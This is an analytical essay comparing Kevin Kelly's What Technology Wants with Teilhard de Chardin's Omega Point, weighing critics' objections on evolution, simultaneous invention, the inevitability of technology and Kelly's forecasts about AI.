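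Kelly can measure the flow of energy. He borrows a chart from the physicist Eric Chaisson that ranks things by the energy passing through each gram of them per second. The Sun ranks surprisingly low, at about two ergs per gram per second, because its output is spread over an enormous mass. Plants rank above stars, animals above plants, brains above bodies, and a Pentium chip above everything. Kelly concludes that, of all lasting things in the known universe, the chip is the most energetically active.

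Kelly's ranking by energy flow per gram depends heavily on what is weighed. A two-kilogram laptop that uses 50 watts comes to about 250,000 ergs per gram per second, less than twice the figure for a human brain. The chip ranks so high because Kelly leaves out the weight of the case, battery and fan, without which it would not run for long. Energy flow is also a poor guide to order, since an electric kettle has a much higher flow per gram than a brain. Kelly also compares the chip to a slow nuclear explosion, but he gives the energy of a one-megaton bomb as 100 quadrillion ergs, which is about 1/400,000 of the correct figure.

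### Repeated evolution

Kelly's better argument comes from convergence in the biologist's sense. He writes that the camera-like eye evolved six times, echolocation four times and the venomous sting at least twelve. Ichthyosaurs and porpoises both descended from four-legged land animals and evolved fish-like shapes.

Kelly explains the course of evolution by three forces. Natural selection adapts organisms to their surroundings, and historical accident sends them down one of several possible paths. The third force, structure, includes the limits set by physics and chemistry and the patterns that complex systems fall into by themselves. Kelly compares a species to a river. Adaptation and accident shape its particular banks, but structure makes it a river. He thinks that structure makes the broad forms of life inevitable and that mainstream biologists neglect it.

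Natural selection can explain most of Kelly's examples without self-organization. Water resists a swimming reptile and a swimming mammal in the same way, so natural selection should favour similar shapes. Kelly mentions six lineages of dinosaurs whose fingers shortened in parallel, but Bob Bakker, the palaeontologist he quotes, attributes the change to "directional natural selection". Kelly also observes that similar deserts do not all produce a kangaroo rat, which is a good reason to doubt that kangaroo rats are inevitable.

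Kelly's most striking case is rhodopsin, the protein that detects light in the eye, which he says evolved twice. Proteins are chains of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds, so a chain of 100 has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³⁰. Kelly swaps the two numbers and gets 10³⁹. This error doesn't weaken his argument, because the larger number makes a repeat look even less likely. But microbial and animal rhodopsins have very different sequences, although they share a general shape and a light-absorbing molecule. If they arose separately, a similar design evolved twice, and a great many sequences may fit that design.

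Kelly also cites an experiment by Richard Lenski at Michigan State University, who put identical *E. coli* in separate flasks and let them breed for 40,000 generations, freezing samples along the way. The populations developed similar traits through mutations in roughly the same places, though the details differed. This supports Kelly, but only for identical bacteria in identical flasks. He does not mention that, after more than 30,000 generations, only one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, a result that fits Gould's argument that evolution depends on contingency.

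Gould wrote that *Homo sapiens* is "an entity, not a tendency". Kelly reverses the phrase and argues that a replay of evolution would produce a mind again. Teilhard would have agreed, but the evidence from repetition is weakest here. Coyne asks why, if intelligence like ours is such an asset, it evolved only once. Collins, in *Kelly’s What Technology Wants*, is open to the idea that intelligence is likely, but does not think one example in over four billion years makes a strong case.

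### Simultaneous invention

In technology, Kelly replaces adaptation with human intention and keeps the other two forces. This is sensible, since people design their tools, but it weakens his claim that technology extends biological evolution. Evgeny Morozov argues in *A Severe Maverick Complex* (The New Republic) that Kelly would need to find technological counterparts to variation, selection and retention, the parts of Darwin's theory that everyone accepts. Kelly instead compares the two processes by their complexity and progress. Morozov adds that even if biological evolution did have a direction, technology need not share it.

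The evidence from technology does not depend on the biology, though, and some of it is very good. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied to patent the telephone on the same day in 1876. Historians have counted 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison. During the Second World War, six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States separately found the formula for the critical mass of a nuclear chain reaction, while secrecy kept most of them from sharing results. In a 1974 survey of 1,718 American scientists, 46 per cent believed somebody had anticipated their work once or twice, and another 16 per cent said it had happened more often.

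Coyne does not find it mysterious that an invention appears at about the same time in several places, because people with similar brains are building on the same earlier inventions. The nuclear teams, for instance, had all started from the same published physics. This explanation is compatible with a modest version of Kelly's thesis, that once the parts are available and enough people want the result, somebody will probably put them together. But it does not imply that the whole sequence of inventions had to happen.

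Kelly's statistics don't show that either. The psychologist Dean Simonton pooled 1,546 cases and counted how many discoveries had two discoverers, how many had three, and so on. The counts followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern of rare chance events. Kelly takes this to mean that the individual inventor hardly matters. But in a Poisson distribution, some possible discoveries have no discoverer. If the average is one discoverer per possible discovery, about 37 per cent have none. The counts are therefore compatible with many possible inventions never having been made.

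Critics also point to inventions that seem to have appeared only once. Coyne's example is the wheel, which he says reached the Americas only with Europeans. This is not quite right, because potters in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay animals. They found the idea independently, as Kelly would predict, but it did not have the same consequences there, since nobody built carts.

### Trends, inevitability and wants

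Kelly's 2010 list has thirteen trends, which the historian David Nye gives in American Scientist (2011) as efficiency, opportunity, emergence, complexity, diversity, specialization, ubiquity, freedom, mutualism, beauty, sentience, structure and evolvability. Complexity, diversity, specialization and evolvability were already on the 1994 list. Mutualism is close to the earlier list's codependency, and ubiquity roughly corresponds to its growing number of individuals. Irreversibility is no longer listed, though Kelly argues elsewhere in the book that technologies almost never die out. He found that every farm tool on a page of an 1894–95 mail-order catalogue could still be bought new.

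The new list makes technology look much better, because most people would like more freedom, beauty and opportunity, while few want more of the codependency on the earlier list. Nye calls the new list arbitrary and doubts that its items go together, asking for example whether more structure brings more freedom. Sentience is the addition closest to Teilhard, though Kelly treats it as one of thirteen trends, while Teilhard made the growth of mind the whole direction of evolution.

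Some of these trends are uncontroversial. Coyne accepts that species are on average more complex than they were when life began, and there are clearly more kinds of machine than there used to be. A trend in beauty is harder to assess without a way to measure it.

Kelly's claim that the trends were inevitable is much stronger. He defends it by saying that only the general idea of an invention is inevitable, so the electric bulb was inevitable but its tungsten coil was not. Coyne objects that this makes the theory too general to disprove, and Early Indications' *Review Essay* (2010) also calls the central hypothesis untestable. The objection is fair to the theory as a whole, though particular cases, such as Lenski's flasks, can still count for or against it.

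Kelly's talk of what technology wants has annoyed his critics most, and they trace it to various sources. In *My NYT review of What Technology Wants* (2010), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True, Coyne calls Kelly's view of evolution "unidirectional and teleological" and suspects that Kelly's Christianity lies behind it. He adds that when the journalist Robert Krulwich told Kelly at a public event that most biologists see no inherent direction in evolution, Kelly replied, "Well, they're wrong!" A reader, not Coyne, brought up Teilhard in the comments, in a quotation about biologists' abandonment of progress. Nye compares Kelly to McLuhan, and Morozov thinks he owes most to Winner and the economist Friedrich Hayek. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had complained in 1995 that *Out of Control* treated networks as mystical objects and neglected their mechanisms, and she does not mention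 Teilhard either.

In *Technophilia's Big Tent*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, the historian of technology Edward Tenner writes that Vernadsky and Teilhard influenced the idea of the technium. He adds that Kelly does not see the technium as a spiritual principle. Tenner gives no evidence for the influence. Kelly's reading of Vernadsky is well documented, but the claim about Teilhard is only a reviewer's impression.

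Coyne is unfair in one respect, when he says that Kelly believes external forces drive evolution towards goals. Kelly attributes the forces to chemistry and self-organization and denies that they are supernatural. Joseph Reagle more accurately calls the technium "teleonomic". Teleonomy is goal-like behaviour without a goal in anyone's mind, such as a heart pumping blood. Reagle complains that Kelly never identifies the question as one of teleonomy and largely ignores decades of earlier debate.

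Hearts have the function of pumping blood because natural selection kept the animals whose hearts did it well. Selection cannot have given Kelly's technium as a whole a function in this way, because there is only one technium and it has no rivals or offspring. The technium may still have tendencies, but they would not be functions, just as reaching the sea is not a river's function.

In Nonzero's *Artificial Intelligence and the Noosphere*, an essay that starts from Teilhard, Robert Wright suspects that natural selection on Earth was set in motion for some purpose. He thinks the purpose could come from natural selection among universes, without God or any other intelligent being. If universes reproduced, and those that gave rise to minds left more descendants, minds would have a function in a universe much as hearts do in a body. This selection would also supply the competition that the technium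 lacks. But it requires a population of reproducing universes, and we have observed only one universe.

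## Where the process leads and what it asks of people

### The Omega Point

Teilhard derives the Omega Point near the end of *The Phenomenon of Man* by extending his law of complexity-consciousness into the future. If evolution has been a rise in consciousness, he reasons, it should end in a supreme consciousness, which must have whatever is best in ours. He thinks the best part of our consciousness is reflection, the ability to say "I" and to gather the world around a single centre, so the end of evolution must be personal. He knows this will sound naive to educated readers, who have learned from physics to think of ultimate reality as impersonal energy.

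He then considers what would have to survive in such a consciousness. Followers of Marx, he says, are content for people to live on in their ideas, discoveries and works of art. Teilhard thinks this would be "a colossal wastage", because works are only the shadow of the person who made them. The person's own centre is what matters, and nobody can give it away. He concludes that minds must enter Omega whole and stay distinct there.

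In support, Teilhard offers a general rule that union differentiates, so that the cells of a body or the members of a society become more themselves by joining together. Cells are an awkward example, because a body makes skin cells different from nerve cells but also sheds skin cells by the million, which shows that union can produce variety without preserving individuals. Love is a better example. Lovers, he says, possess themselves most fully when they say they are lost in each other. Communism and National Socialism had produced "the ant-hill instead of brotherhood", and he thought they failed because they tried to unite people by everything except love.

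Teilhard also insists that Omega already exists. He argues that nobody can love an anonymous collective or something that will appear only in the remote future, so Omega must be present now to draw people together. It must also lie outside time and space, because whatever rests on the Earth will vanish with the Earth, and people will not keep striving for something that is bound to perish. He concludes that Omega has four attributes: autonomy, actuality (existing now), irreversibility and transcendence.

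These arguments start from what people would need to keep going, so at most they show that belief in Omega would be useful. Even that is doubtful, since people plant trees for great-grandchildren who do not exist yet. Teilhard rules out an early end to humanity in much the same way. He grants that a comet, a plague or a war could destroy us, but is sure that none will, because thought has arisen only once on Earth and the universe would be absurd if it failed. Steinhart, who is sympathetic, treats this confidence as religious faith.

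In *The Christian Phenomenon*, the epilogue to his book, Teilhard de Chardin (1955) identifies Omega with the Christian God and admits that he would probably never have formed the hypothesis without his faith, which gave him its "speculative model". He then offers the match between Christianity and Omega as a cross-check on the theory, but the match was bound to be good if he modelled Omega on the Christian God.

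In the meantime, Teilhard wants people to love one another and do more research. He complains that the world spends less on pure science in a year than on one large warship. He also calls for "a nobly human form of eugenics", which he says has yet to be discovered. The German government was already sterilizing people by force when he wrote this. He does not say who would decide what counts as noble.

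### An endless game

Kelly's process has no final state. In *Out of Control* he had already said that evolution moves towards possibilities, and one of the book's nine closing rules is to have many goals and pursue no optimum. In the last chapter of his 2010 book, he develops this with the theologian James Carse's division of games into finite and infinite. A finite game such as chess has fixed rules and ends when somebody wins. People play an infinite game to keep playing, which requires them to change its rules. Kelly counts evolution, mind and the technium as infinite games. War is a finite game because it leaves a winner and cuts off options, whereas two men who make peace might go on to build a town or write an opera.

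By this standard the Omega Point would be a failure, since it ends the game. Teilhard would have answered that the game will end anyway, when the Earth does. Kelly more or less accepts this. At the Carnegie Council on the day the book came out, an audience member asked him about limits to infinite progress. Kelly replied that he did not think progress was infinite, only that the room left is so large that "it could be infinite to us". This answer is reasonable and would disappoint only people who need their work to last forever.

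Kelly clearly drew on Carse. He names Carse's book as the source, says it altered his thinking about "life, the universe, and everything", and lists Carse among the experts he consulted. Teilhard may also have influenced this chapter through the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kelly quotes Kurzweil's claim in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that evolution moves towards our conception of God without quite reaching it, and adds that if there is a God, the technium is heading straight for it. Steinhart cites nearly the same sentence of Kurzweil's as a weak version of the Omega Point. He thinks that many believers in human enhancement adopted Teilhard's scheme, partly through the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler, without knowing where it came from. Kelly certainly read Kurzweil, but the only evidence here that Kurzweil drew on Teilhard is Steinhart's interpretation, so Teilhard's influence by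 this route is at best indirect.

Kelly also draws on process theology, which holds that God develops along with the world. He describes God as a perfect process, or "God-as-Verb", who sets out rules that unfold into an infinite game. In this view, the self-organization of life, mind and technology reflects God's own becoming. Teilhard's God also enters matter and gathers the world to himself, but he remains at the "divine focus" beyond it. In Kelly's sketch, which is about a page long, God has no such fixed point.

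Kelly's argument for the trends, and for the duty he draws from them, does not use God as a premise. Some readers have suspected that his faith drives the theory. Utopia or Dystopia's *What Humanity Wants*, an admiring review, describes him as a born-again Christian, and he writes warmly of God, saying that we can see more of God in a mobile phone than in a tree frog. But he also says that his story of self-creation can do with or without a creator, and an atheist could accept the infinite game without the theology. Teilhard's account depends on its theology, because without it nothing would draw evolution forward.

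### The duty to increase technology

Kelly's ethical argument begins with the claim that every new technology gives people new choices. Each person has a unique mix of talents, but many talents need a particular tool. Mozart needed the piano, Van Gogh needed cheap oil paint and Hitchcock needed the film camera. People with equal gifts must have died before anyone invented the tools they needed, and others must be alive now whose tools don't yet exist. If we fail to enlarge other people's possibilities, we diminish them, which Kelly calls "unforgivable". He concludes that we have a moral obligation to increase "the best of technology" for people now and in the future.

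The examples support a duty to share existing technologies at least as well as a duty to invent new ones. Many children alive today will never touch a piano, which has existed for three centuries, and giving them one would release more talent than inventing another instrument. Kelly partly concedes this in his Carnegie Council talk, where he adds that people also need clean water, food and education. New technologies can also take choices away. He says that the best cathedral builder of a thousand years ago would still find a few cathedrals to work on today, but the second-best might not.

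Kelly also needs a standard for judging what counts as "the best of technology." He borrows one from the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster, who advised people always to act in ways that increase the number of choices. Kelly says a good possibility is one that leads to more good possibilities. This definition is circular, as he partly admits by calling the game paradoxical. It also doesn't help us compare a few important choices with many trivial ones. He grants that choices are worth little without values to guide them, but he does not say which values.

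Kelly quotes Wendell Berry, the Kentucky farmer and essayist, who questioned the nineteenth century's belief that machinery would improve people morally: "How could the steam-engine make men better?" Kelly replies that Berry's idea of technology is too narrow. He says a legal system is also a technology, a sort of software that runs on paper, and that it makes people better by encouraging fairness and restraining their worse impulses. But he adds that nothing can force people to be good, and that technology can only give them the chance.

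Berry would probably agree about the law, but his question was about steam engines. Kelly answers it by widening the meaning of "technology" to include something that does improve people, so that everything else called technology shares the credit. In The New Republic, Evgeny Morozov mocks this argument as "human rights, therefore full-body scanners". Kelly has a better answer to Berry's further doubt about whether someone with good values needs much technology at all. He accepts that a monk or a hermit may need very little, but points out that most people, given the chance, have chosen the wider possibilities of a rich civilization.

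### Choosing within the inevitable

A duty to promote technology makes sense only if people can affect what happens, but Kelly also holds that the main stages of technology are inevitable. He reconciles the two by comparing technology to a person growing up. Nobody chooses to become a teenager, but delinquency is not inevitable, and he sees the same difference between telephones and the iPhone. Electrification was unavoidable, but engineers could have built it around alternating or direct current, and governments could have favoured patents or not. Bookforum's reviewer wondered whether this was a rather degraded arena for free will. It is bigger than the iPhone example suggests, though, because Kelly also says we can set up mass education to favour either equality or excellence, which is a major political choice.

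Kelly places history between the inevitable and the chosen, since early decisions can become hard to reverse. His example is the story that Roman chariots fixed the width of roads, then of railways, and finally of the space shuttle's booster rockets, which had to travel by rail through a tunnel. Kelly says the rockets could not be much wider than the track, which is 4 feet 8½ inches wide, but they were about 12 feet across. Historical lock-in is real, but the rockets are a poor example of it.

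Kelly's best example of deliberate choice is the Amish, the Protestant communities known for their horses and buggies, whom he studied in Pennsylvania for the book. They decide together which machines to accept, and they judge by trial instead of theory. When a new machine appears, a keen member asks the bishop for permission to try it, and the neighbours watch how it affects his family and the community. If they don't like the effects, he has to give it up. Many Amish refuse mains electricity but run workshop tools on compressed air from a diesel engine.

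Kelly admires how selectively the Amish adopt technology and does something similar at home, where his three children grew up without television. But he thinks they fall short of the duty people have to others. They rely on outsiders to invent and manufacture the things they adopt, and they end school at about fourteen, which closes off many careers. This criticism is fair by his own standard. However, the Amish are a problem for his claim that resisting the technium is unwise. They can choose the form of their technology because they are willing to refuse it altogether and have an authority that can enforce the refusal.

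### Who does the choosing

Kelly's critics ask who chooses technologies for most people, who have no bishop to do it. The historian David Nye, whose *Technology Matters* is second on Kelly's reading list, wrote in American Scientist that historians of technology would deny "almost unanimously" that technology wants anything. On this view, a tool is inert until people decide whether and how to use it. Boing Boing's admiring *Kevin Kelly's WHAT TECHNOLOGY WANTS* (2010) also objects that Kelly understates how far monopolies, and companies that capture their regulators, can distort technical progress.

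Morozov makes this argument most forcefully in The New Republic. He asks whether Facebook's redefinition of privacy at the time was an "ordained trajectory" or just a company trying to maximize its profit. He cites a 2007 report that about fifty thousand minors were mining cobalt, a metal used in phone batteries, in Congo and Zambia. He argues that saying technology wants this excuses the mining companies. He also objects to counting choices without asking whose they are. For example, Kenyan policemen can now take bribes by mobile phone, which makes them harder to catch. Technology has given them more options at everyone else's expense.

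Kelly has partial answers to some of this. Morozov says that Kelly's biological theory cannot explain why the QWERTY keyboard beat a supposedly better layout, but Kelly attributes accidents of that sort to history. The case of the Kenyan policemen is harder for him to answer, because his rule is to increase choices and it provides no way to weigh one person's choices against another's. His own example of North Korea raises the same difficulty. Satellite pictures show the country dark at night between its bright neighbours, and Kelly, following the economist Paul Romer, calls this a map of technological choice. He is right that policy caused the darkness, but the people living in it did not choose the policy.

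The literary scholar Alan Jacobs criticized Kelly in The New Atlantis in response to a later essay, in which Kelly said that mass surveillance is coming whether we like it or not, because "that is the bias of digital technology". Kelly would not have designed such a world, and thinks it would be hell if ordinary people were watched but could not watch back. He recommends that everyone be able to watch everyone. Jacobs accuses him of a habitual "offloading of responsibility from human beings to our tools", and asks why he is so confident that the hellish version won't happen. Jacobs thinks this confidence is religious, and traces it to George Bernard Shaw, who preached a God still struggling to exist through human effort. Shaw's God is closer than Teilhard's to the unfinished God of Kelly's last chapter.

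The surveillance essay shows a weakness in Kelly's scheme. Once he classes surveillance as inevitable, only its form is open to debate, and a government that wants the one-way form has more power over the outcome than the people it watches. Calling something inevitable can also help make it happen, if opponents give up.

In an early 2023 interview, Noahpinion's *Kevin Kelly, editor, author, and futurist*, Kelly explained how he thinks people steer technology, though he was not replying to these reviewers. Individuals steer it by what they use or ignore, as viewers did when they began watching programmes on demand. Governments steer it by regulation, which he accepts but thinks should wait for evidence of harm. He praises the restriction of DDT, which ended its mass use on crops but kept it for killing mosquitoes in villages. Inventors and companies steer technology by solving the problems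 that earlier products caused. He doubts prohibitions ever work for long, and says people can steer only the technologies they engage with.

This partly answers the objection, because it gives people a role. But it treats a user who mutes an account and the company that designs the platform as if both were simply steering, when the company has far more control. In the same interview Kelly says that the technium's tendencies are independent of humans, and gives copying as an example. He says anyone who tries to stop it, including artists who object to the use of their work for training AI, is going "against the grain of the system". Yet the artists are in dispute with particular companies, and courts and legislatures can decide it either way, so the example illustrates Morozov's argument well.

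### Many minds instead of one

Kelly's forecasts about AI follow from his preference for variety. At the Carnegie Council in 2010, he predicted that engineers would build many kinds of mind that biology could not produce, most of them unlike ours. He said a pocket calculator is already such a mind, better than we are at arithmetic and useless at everything else. He thought we would need all these minds because ours probably can't understand the universe alone. Teilhard also wanted minds to remain different, but unlike Kelly, he thought they needed a centre to hold them together.

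This makes him sceptical of the singularity, the idea that machines will improve themselves so fast that human life changes beyond recognition. In a 2010 reading list he called it "a brand-new myth for our age", unlikely to be true but probably very influential. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay for Wired, he argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so there is no single scale on which machines could overtake us. He saw no evidence that intelligence can grow without limit, and he thought that even a very intelligent machine would have to wait for slow experiments before it could cure a disease.

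The last of these points is the strongest. The first does not rule out superhuman AI. No single scale measures athletic ability, yet one decathlete can beat another in all ten events. A machine could also transform people's lives without being better than them at everything.

By 2023 Kelly thought that AI would eventually matter more than fire or electricity, but that this would take centuries. In an interview with Noahpinion, he predicted thousands of specialized AIs, each better at its job than a general one, and suggested thinking of them as "artificial aliens". He compared the chatbots of the day to interns whose work somebody has to check. He said engineers had reproduced only perception and pattern matching, out of perhaps a dozen modes of human thought, and had made no real progress with deductive reasoning.

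That last judgement is badly out of date. By late 2026 AI systems were proving famous open conjectures in mathematics, with computers checking every step. Specialized systems have not prevailed as he expected either, since the leading general-purpose models also write software and often complete jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. His coinage "dumbsmarten", for machines that are brilliant at some things and stupid at others, has aged better, because these models' abilities remain uneven.

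Kelly has changed his mind about one forecast that bears on his ethics. In 2010 he bet that most technology would stay simple, and thought it only remotely possible that the most complex things in daily use would become too complex for any one person to understand. When Cooperman (2023) asked him in *The Technium, and how Kevin Kelly Changed His Mind* whether he still held to the bet, Kelly answered that "we are moving towards #3", the outcome he had thought least likely. If he is right, people will have to choose among machines that none of them understands. The Amish method could still work, because people can watch what a machine does to their neighbours without knowing how it works, but they must also be able to stop using it.
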